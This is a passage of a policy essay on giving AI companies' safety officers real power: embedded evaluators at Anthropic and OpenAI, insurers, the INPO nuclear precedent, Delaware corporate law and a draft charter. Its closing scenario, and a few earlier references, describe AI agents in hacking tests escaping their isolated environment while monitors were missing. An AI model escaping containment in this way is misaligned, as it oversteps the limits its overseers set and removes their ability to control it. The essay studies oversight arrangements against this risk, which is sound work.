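At least at Anthropic, embedded evaluators have more access than the accord requires. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture.

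Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. So far, METR is the only evaluator with these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that does narrower reviews for Anthropic, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's version is more restricted. In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to study its models in training and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

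If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

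Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had embedded evaluators voluntarily but thought it fell short of Altman's pledge. He quotes Apollo's terms, which let it publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. A safety officer who wanted to tell an evaluator about a fight with the chief executive would therefore be in a much better position at Anthropic.

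METR has already shown that it will embarrass a company that gave it access. Separately from the embedded program, it spent about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's public risk report "overall understates" how fast its work was accelerating. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reported this in early November, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. METR also said that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely it could describe the acceleration.

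Still, an evaluator's only power over a lab is publicity. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke, and that METR's staff have close social ties to people at the labs. METR has since criticised the risk report, so the worry about friendship seems slightly weaker, but his point about authority still holds. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank has no power to remove its examiners.

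### Insurers and large customers

An insurer could make its cover depend on how the company treats its safety officer. Investment funds already use similar "key person" clauses, which let investors suspend new investments if a named manager leaves. An AI company's liability policy could require it to notify the insurer within a day of dismissing the officer, and could exclude harm from a model released over the officer's objection. These terms would give the finance chief a reason to take the officer's side.

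The insurer would care only about its own exposure. If the policy pays at most $500 million and the disaster costs $10 billion, the insurer bears 5% of the cost. It may not want even that much. Insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) urges governments to settle the outstanding requests one way or the other. If regulators allow the exclusions and insurers adopt them, insurers will have no leverage over the companies.

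Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits and explicit AI insurance in their purchasing rules. A large customer could add a clause about the safety officer to such a contract. But customers mostly want the next model soon, and a hospital that has rebuilt its records system around a model won't cancel over one dispute it hears about.

### How nuclear utilities watched each other

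American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral and the first captain of Nautilus, so the industry took some of its habits directly from Rickover's navy.

About every two years, INPO sends a team of roughly 20 people, some on loan from other utilities, to spend two weeks at a plant. They watch control-room crews, look over maintenance work and question managers. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. For years its president showed every plant's rating, by name, to the chief executives at a closed annual meeting, so an executive who might ignore his own plant manager had to face peers who knew his plant had rated poorly. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought this embarrassment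 in front of equals was one of its most effective tools.

INPO can't shut a plant, but other organisations attach consequences to its opinion. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires every plant to carry property insurance, so a utility that INPO expelled could lose its insurance and then have trouble keeping its licence.

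The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, condemning the way it ran the plant, and within months its two most senior executives had gone. Peer pressure removed the executives, which a regulator rarely does, but only after the NRC had stopped the plant from earning money.

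The record since then is good. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO can't take credit for all of the improvement.

The utilities cooperated because each paid for the others' accidents. After Three Mile Island, regulators imposed expensive changes on plants whose owners had done nothing wrong. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every reactor owner owes up to about $166 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.7 billion for an accident in another state. Utilities in 1979 also sold power in their own territories, so a neighbour's disaster didn't bring them new customers.

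AI companies suffer much less from one another's accidents than nuclear utilities did in 1979. The Hugging Face attack hurt OpenAI's rivals somewhat, since it led to closer scrutiny of the whole industry, and other companies then admitted to similar incidents. But a customer who leaves OpenAI after an accident may well go to Anthropic or Google, so an AI company can gain from a competitor's disaster in a way that a utility couldn't.

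Congress could change this with a version of the Price-Anderson Act for AI. If each of five leading companies owed up to $5 billion after a catastrophe at any of them, all five would want inspectors in each other's labs and would want to know if a rival had dismissed its safety officer. An AI institute modeled on INPO would have to add protection for individual managers, which INPO doesn't provide. It would also need a regulator with the power to order shutdowns. Without one, it would be in the position INPO was in at Peach Bottom before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in March 1987.

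| Backer | Learns of a dispute | Protects the officer | Makes the ruling stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state, for Naval Reactors | Directly from the director | Two Secretaries must agree to a removal | Yes, it owns the ships |
| State attorneys general | Usually late | Only if a settlement provides for it | In court, where an agreement or law applies |
| California's SB 53 | Reports to directors and the state | Against retaliation, through the courts | Small fines |
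| European Commission | Can demand documents | Mostly for staff in Europe | Can restrict a model in the EU |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint | Standing federal examiners | As a whistleblower | A 72-hour halt, then a court |
| White House Accord | Board committee only | No | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Quickly, if staff talk | No | Publicity only |
| Insurers and customers | If the contract requires notice | Could, by contract | Can withdraw cover or business |
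| INPO, for reactors | Inspections | No | Through insurance and the NRC |

### When the government wants speed

Someone who distrusts the government will object that the state may be the least suitable body to back a safety officer. It may want the model sooner than the company does, or want it for purposes the officer would refuse to approve.

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might control. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related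 designation while it heard the case. The dispute was about how the military could use a model, not a safety officer's ruling. But an officer who refused to remove a safeguard for a military customer could expect the same treatment, and if the Pentagon were also the officer's protector, it would have a conflict of interest.

The day he signed the accord, the President also vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (2026). At the same time, Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that his administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". An officer can't rely on a government that blocks models for reasons it doesn't publish, because nobody can predict whether it will support a particular ruling.

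Even a regulator created for safety can yield to a company's financial interests. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to shut by the end of December so that inspectors could look for cracks. Its owner wanted to wait for a refuelling in the spring, and the two sides settled on mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving about a centimetre of steel to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. INPO's inspectors had missed the damage too.

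The usual answer is that an officer should have several backers with different interests, because a company or a President would struggle to win over all of them. This has some merit, since California was preparing to sue one company while the White House was encouraging companies to police themselves. The executive order on Naval Reactors applies the same idea within a single government by involving two Secretaries.

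The number of backers matters less than whether their powers overlap. Suppose there are three, and each does its work properly two times in three. If one only learns of disputes, another only protects the officer and another only enforces rulings, all three have to succeed, which happens about 30% of the time. If each could do all of the work alone, at least one would succeed about 96% of the time, provided their failures were unconnected. Today's backers look more like the first arrangement. METR learns of disputes but has no enforcement power, and the attorney general, who does, learns of them late. The attorney general would learn sooner if METR could report directly when an officer is overruled, but Anthropic's redaction rules would have to allow it.

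Congress could also remove several backers at once by passing a federal law that overrides state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation would leave states free to go beyond the federal minimum. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval. Amodei doesn't want compliance with that law to protect companies from being sued for the harm they cause. If Congress passed a weak federal law that displaced California's, an officer at OpenAI or Anthropic would depend mostly on a federal government that has promised not to slow the officer's employer down.

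## What would the charter of such an office have to say?

A useful charter would list the decisions that need the safety officer's agreement, make the team that wants to go ahead prove its case, and take dismissal out of the chief executive's hands. It would also have to be in a document that the board can't rewrite alone. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both Delaware corporations, and a Delaware board can take back nearly any power it gives an employee. The officer's power is much firmer if it is in the certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state. (Lawyers often call that document the company's charter. Here "charter" means the rules of the safety office.)

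### A model charter

This draft is for an imaginary company with a safety committee of five outside directors and a separate body of trustees who own no shares.

1. **Decisions.** Nobody may start or resume a large training run, start or resume a hazardous evaluation, put a new model to internal use or release it until the officer agrees in writing. The officer decides whether an activity falls under this clause.
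2. **Proof.** The team that wants to go ahead must show that it has met the officer's written conditions. Each refusal must state what evidence would change the ruling. If the officer misses a deadline, the request goes to the committee and does not count as approved.
3. **Appointment.** The committee chooses the officer, who must have technical experience with frontier models, and the trustees must approve the choice.
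4. **Term.** The officer serves six years and can't serve again.
5. **Removal.** The committee and the trustees must both agree to dismiss the officer, and only for serious misconduct, incapacity or neglect of duty. A refusal stays in force after the officer who made it has left.
6. **Money and staff.** The committee sets the office's budget and computing allowance three years ahead. The officer hires the staff.
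7. **Access.** The officer's staff may read any log, test any model and question any employee in private, without asking a manager.
8. **Emergency stop.** The officer or the deputy on duty may halt any activity listed in clause 1 at once. Only the officer or the committee may let it restart.
9. **Appeal.** The chief executive may appeal to the committee, which must meet within five days and hear both sides. Overruling the officer takes four of the five votes and written reasons. The work stays stopped in the meantime.
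10. **Dissent.** Any employee may file a written objection, which goes to the committee unedited.
11. **Outside reports.** The officer tells a named outside body within 24 hours about any override, attempted dismissal or refusal of access.

Pay would need a clause too, with people who hold no shares fixing the amount for the whole term.

### Which decisions, and who has to prove what

The narrowest version of the first clause would cover only release, and so would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. The widest would copy Naval Reactors, where, under the order published by the Reagan Library, the director supervises "all technical aspects" of the Navy's nuclear propulsion work. An AI company runs too many experiments for one office to approve them all, so the draft covers four kinds of decision. This gives teams a reason to call a hazardous evaluation an infrastructure test, or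 to split a training run into pieces that each fall below the threshold. The officer therefore has to decide what the clause covers.

A company can also formally keep a veto while requiring its holder to consent. A Delaware court opinion describes a founder whose company needed his approval for major transactions. After a stockholder sued, he agreed to consent to any action a board committee found in the company's best interests. A safety officer with that obligation could only make recommendations.

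The draft charter puts the burden of proof on the team. The weakest rule would require the officer to show that an activity is dangerous, as NASA's managers required of Columbia's engineers. A middle rule would favor whichever side has the better evidence. The Naval Reactors order doesn't mention a burden of proof, and the director hardly needs one, because he sets the standards and the builders have to meet them. A company could make this clause meaningless by keeping the conditions so vague that any report satisfies them. It could also send the officer 4,000 pages on a Friday and require a decision by Monday, so a missed deadline shouldn't count as approval.

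### Hiring, dismissal and money

The chief executive, the board or the trustees could each appoint the officer alone. Requiring two bodies to agree comes closest to Naval Reactors, where two Secretaries need the President's approval to appoint the director. A chief executive could get around this requirement by leaving the post empty. The search might take a year, during which an acting officer who wants the permanent job would approve whatever is submitted. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's bylaws determine how a vacancy is filled, and the board fills it if they have no rule. The bylaws could make the deputy the automatic replacement and give the deputy the same protection against dismissal as the officer.

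The term at Naval Reactors is eight years, which is a long time in AI. Eight years ago OpenAI had only just published its first GPT model, and an expert from that time who had since stopped doing research would be a poor judge of today's systems. A single six-year term is a compromise, and an officer who can't be reappointed has no reason to court the people who would decide on reappointment. But Delaware law also lets the bylaws or a board resolution define an officer's title and duties. A board could keep the officer in post for all six years but move the right to sign off on models to a new "deployment council".

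At Naval Reactors, two cabinet members must agree to dismiss the director, but their reasons aren't restricted. The draft restricts the reasons too, because a company's directors and trustees may be under more pressure from one chief executive than two cabinet members are from an admiral. Poor judgement isn't misconduct, however, so the company could be unable to remove an officer who refuses too often and would have to appeal each refusal. Requiring two bodies to agree gives the officer little protection if the same people sit on both, and a hostile committee could describe a slow, careful review as neglect of duty.

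The rule that a refusal stays in force after the officer leaves is easy to add and could matter as much as the rest of the clause. If the refusal did not bind a new officer, the chief executive would gain a lot by replacing the old one. Under the draft, the successor can lift the refusal only after the team has met its conditions.

The chief executive could set the office's budget every year, the committee could set it for several years, or the charter could fix it as a share of the company's computing power. Naval Reactors has its own appropriation, and under the order its director manages its finances and must agree to the choice of its staff. A company can fail to deliver even a fixed share. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of future AI, and Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received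 it. The office should therefore control its own computers or be able to interrupt other teams' computing jobs to run its tests.

### Access, stopping and appeal

The Naval Reactors order gives the director direct access to everyone who supervises, operates or maintains a plant. The equivalent at an AI company is a standing right for the safety officer to read logs and question staff, which is stronger than access on request or a regular briefing. A company could comply and still keep the officer uninformed by setting chat messages to delete automatically, or by copying lawyers into every discussion and claiming legal privilege. The officer should therefore be able to decide which records the company keeps.

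The charter could let only the officer order an emergency stop, or it could let any employee stop work for an hour, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposed. The order has no emergency-stop clause, though it does make the director responsible for enforcing safety standards. The main danger is that nobody has built a way to stop the work. In July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping its tests. The office should practise a halt every few months and tell the committee how long it took.

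An exact copy of Naval Reactors would allow no appeal inside the company, since the order doesn't provide for one. The draft allows an appeal because it makes the officer so hard to dismiss. Unless the company's documents require more, three members of a five-member committee are enough for a meeting and a majority of those present can act, so two directors could overrule the officer on appeal. The committee can also act without meeting if all five members agree in writing, so the chief executive could settle the matter by getting their consent by email, without the officer being heard. Delaware lets a company tighten both rules.

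The law gives some protection to directors who side with the safety officer, because they may rely in good faith on an officer's report about something within that officer's expertise. It equally protects directors who rely on the head of research, so it doesn't favour caution.

The order doesn't cover written dissent or reports outside the government. The closest provision is the director's direct access to both Secretaries, each of whom is an outsider to the other's department. A company could keep written dissents in an internal file, send the board a summary, or send it the unedited original. Summaries are the easiest to abuse because a manager writes them. An outside report could go to the public once a year or to a named body immediately. It would achieve little if the company could redact the important parts or chose a body with no power to act. A listed company would have a fair reason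 to want some secrecy, since news of a halted model could move its share price, so the outside body might have to keep a report confidential for a time.

### How far a board can bind itself

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, the board manages the company's business or directs its management, unless the corporation law or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A board that adopts the safety charter as an ordinary policy can therefore repeal it at any meeting.

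An employment contract gives the officer money but hardly any power. *Grimes v. Donald* concerned a chief executive who could treat "unreasonable interference" in his work as a dismissal and collect his severance. A stockholder claimed that the board had given away its authority, but the Delaware courts disagreed, essentially because the board could still interfere if it was willing to pay. A safety officer could have a similar contract, but severance would be a small expense for a company that has just raised $81 billion.

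Boards can also dismiss almost anyone. In April 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, upheld the dismissal of the long-serving chief executive of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026) concludes from the case that strong financial results don't protect an executive, and a safety officer who has just delayed a product would not have such results to cite.

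The main recent dispute over how far a board can limit its own powers involved the investment bank Moelis & Company. It had agreed with its founder, Ken Moelis, that the board needed his prior approval for 18 kinds of action, including the annual budget and the removal of senior officers. A pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that the 18 requirements together violated section 141(a) and were void. The court applied a test from a 1956 case, which asks whether an arrangement removes "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgement.

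The Delaware General Assembly responded within months with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024). Since 1 August 2024, section 122(18) of the Delaware Code has let a company promise its stockholders by contract that it won't take certain actions without someone's approval. The Act also confirmed that any contract or delegation that empowers an officer to act for the company remains subject to section 141(a). It gave investors, but not employees, a clear right to hold vetoes.

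The amendment didn't apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Court of Chancery's decision. It held that any provisions that violated section 141(a) were voidable rather than void (Stark, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery on Significant Governance Case*). A voidable provision stands until someone successfully challenges it, and the pension fund had sued too late. The court didn't decide whether the provisions violated the section.

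In June, the judge who had made the 2024 ruling read the Supreme Court as accepting that all 18 requirements could lawfully have been in the company's certificate of incorporation (Laster, 2026, *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.*). On his reading, it doesn't matter how detailed such requirements are, and there seems to be no core of board power that a certificate can't limit. If he is right, a certificate could probably require a safety officer's agreement before a test restarts. But he was drawing implications that the Supreme Court hadn't spelled out, in a case where both sides wanted a settlement approved. Both cases also involved vetoes held by founders who owned shares, so it is less certain how a court would treat an employee's veto.

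**The certificate of incorporation** is the strongest place a company acting alone can put the charter. To amend it, the board must first recommend the change and the stockholders must then approve it. A company can't make its certificate unamendable, but it can require a very large majority or the consent of a particular class of shares for changes. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board and the founders' share carries 50.1% of the general vote. Under the ordinary rules, removing a safety clause would therefore need the agreement of both the founders and a board with a majority of directors chosen by the Trust. That is fairly close to the Naval Reactors arrangement with two Secretaries, except that the chief executive is one of the founders.

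**A special share** could give the trustees a say over the officer's dismissal. *Chancery Rejects Validity of "New Wave" Stockholder Agreement Terms* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) notes the court's remark that a board with authority to issue preferred stock could create a "golden share" with voting rights and the right to appoint directors. The terms of such a share become part of the certificate. Anthropic already has classes of this kind. Besides the Trust's shares, its prospectus provides for Class E shares, which will go to employees other than the founders and carry votes only on certain matters. A share whose only right was to approve the safety officer's removal would fit with these.

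Delaware law also allows a bolder version. A class of shares can elect its own director, and only that class can remove the director without cause. A board committee can consist of one director and exercise the board's powers. The trustees could therefore elect the safety officer to the board, and the certificate could make the officer the only member of a committee that rules on hazardous work. A refusal would then be a decision by a board committee rather than an employee overruling the directors. The officer would also owe a director's duties to the company, which would be awkward at an ordinary corporation but less so at one like Anthropic, whose directors must balance stockholders' profits against a public purpose.

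**A contract** is quicker to arrange. Under the 2024 amendment, a stockholder such as OpenAI's nonprofit can sign a contract with the company that requires the approval of "one or more persons or bodies" before the company acts. This wording seems broad enough to include a safety officer, though the rule about officers' powers might prevent it. If the company breaks the contract, the stockholder can sue the company, but the contract gives it no remedy against the directors. They keep their usual duties and may decide that those duties require a breach.

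A company can also contract with an outsider that owns no shares. In the opinion about the founder's veto, the court observed that a similar veto could well be valid in a commercial agreement, though it was invalid in a governance agreement. An insurer's requirement that the officer sign before cover applies would probably be valid. A contract with an evaluator such as METR would be more open to challenge if its only purpose was to stop the board from overruling an employee.

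The Goosehead settlement has useful wording for an override. The company's founders kept a veto over some decisions, but the board could go ahead without them if it reasonably determined that its legal duties made this necessary. The board normally had to give the founders notice and a chance to be heard at a board meeting before doing so. Laster considered this standard tight because the founders could challenge the board's reasons in court. A safety officer with the same clause would need a clear right to sue and money for legal fees.

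**A statute** is the only route that puts the officer's power beyond the reach of the directors and stockholders, even acting together. The 1984 act gives Naval Reactors similar protection. A company can't adopt a statute by itself, as it can the other routes.

### Ruling without an agreed test

The hardest objection to such a charter is that reactor engineers had agreed physical limits. If a reactor's coolant is too hot, the captain and the engineer can read the same gauge, whatever they think of the mission. An AI safety officer often has to rule on behaviour that nobody can explain, with no measurement that would settle the argument. On this view, the charter would only protect the officer's opinion from being overruled by other people's.

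For some decisions the objection is largely right. Nobody has a reliable test of whether a very capable new model is safe enough to release, and the officer may understand it no better than the chief executive does. The only argument left for letting the officer decide is that the officer gains nothing from the launch, which makes the officer's judgement less biased, though it could still be wrong.

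Many disputes don't depend on such a test, though. After a containment failure, the officer can ask whether anyone has explained how the agent got out, whether the monitors are running, and whether people who didn't build the repair have tried to get past it. Both sides can check the answers without having to agree on how dangerous the model is. The missing monitors at OpenAI in July were a fact that could be checked this way.

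If the charter puts the burden of proof on the team, work stays stopped when the evidence is inconclusive. This also leads to more mistaken refusals. Suppose a company makes 100 requests a year, five of which would cause serious harm. A moderate officer refuses four of those five and 19 of the 95 harmless ones. These refusals are worthwhile if the average harm is more than about five times as bad as the average delay.

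Now suppose a stricter burden of proof means the officer catches 90% of the harmful requests instead of 80%, but doubles mistaken refusals to 38 a year. Every two years, the company avoids one more harmful event and suffers 38 more needless delays. This is worthwhile only if the harm costs at least 38 times as much as a delay. If a delay costs $2 million, the harm has to exceed $76 million. An escape by hundreds of hacking agents might do that much damage, but a slightly rude chatbot wouldn't. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The calculation suggests reserving the strict burden for a short list of dangerous activities and using a lighter one elsewhere.

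Mistaken refusals also reduce safety somewhat. A company that can't run a hazardous evaluation doesn't find out what its model can do, and researchers may be waiting for the results to design better safeguards. If refusals seem arbitrary, staff will describe their work in ways that avoid the officer's review. The committee may also get used to overruling the officer, and then overrule a refusal that matters.

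The charter could require the officer to state what evidence would change a ruling. The team would then know how to address a refusal, and the officer couldn't quietly add a new condition after the team had met the old ones. A refusal could also lapse after 30 days unless the officer renewed it with reasons, though a patient team might then wait it out. Over several years, the written rulings would show which conditions had caught real problems. Naval Reactors also built its standards from experience, but it had more time and a much better understood machine.

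### A dispute over three days

Suppose an agent in a hacking test escapes its isolated environment on a Monday. Engineers fix the flaw that let it out overnight. At 10:00 on Tuesday, the officer refuses to let the tests resume. The chief executive wants them running by 10:00 on Friday because a launch depends on the results.

Under the weak charter, the chief executive must consult the officer for 48 hours and then decides. The strong charter is the draft above.

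| Time | Weak charter | Strong charter |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00 | The officer advises against restarting. | The officer refuses and sets three conditions: an explanation of the escape, working monitors, and a two-day attempt by another team to break out again. |
| Tuesday 16:00 | The officer asks for the logs. The head of testing promises a summary. | The officer's staff are already reading the logs. |
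| Wednesday 10:00 | The summary arrives. The people who made the repair wrote it. | The chief executive appeals. The committee has until Monday at 10:00 to meet. |
| Thursday 10:00 | The consultation ends, and the chief executive decides to restart. | The team has met the first two conditions, and the break-out attempt begins. |
| Friday 10:00 | The tests resume. | The tests stay stopped. |
| Saturday 10:00 | The tests are in their second day. | The attempt ends. If it found no way out, the officer signs and the tests resume. |
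| Monday 10:00 | The tests continue. The board will read about the dispute in its quarterly report. | If the officer still refuses, the committee hears both sides. Without four votes to overrule, the refusal stands. |

If the repair was sound, the strong charter delayed the company by one day. If a second hole remained, the other team probably found it before the agents did, though two days of trying can't prove that no hole exists. Under the weak charter, no one would have looked for a second hole before the agents did.

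The chief executive could also dismiss the officer on Wednesday. Under the weak charter, the dismissal takes effect immediately, and the deputy sees that objecting can lead to dismissal. Under the strong charter, he needs the approval of both the committee and the trustees, and the officer's refusal stays in force even if they agree. He could also describe the new run as a check of the repaired system rather than a hazardous evaluation, but under the strong charter the officer decides which it is.

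The chief executive's best move is to go to the full board, and the result depends on where the strong charter is written down. Suppose the nine-member board has adopted it only as a policy. Under Delaware's default rules, five directors can meet by telephone on Thursday evening, and three of them can vote to repeal the policy. The tests then resume on Friday at 10:00, when the chief executive wanted. If the charter is in the certificate of incorporation, the stockholders would also have to approve the change. That usually takes a listed company weeks, and the break-out attempt ends on Saturday.
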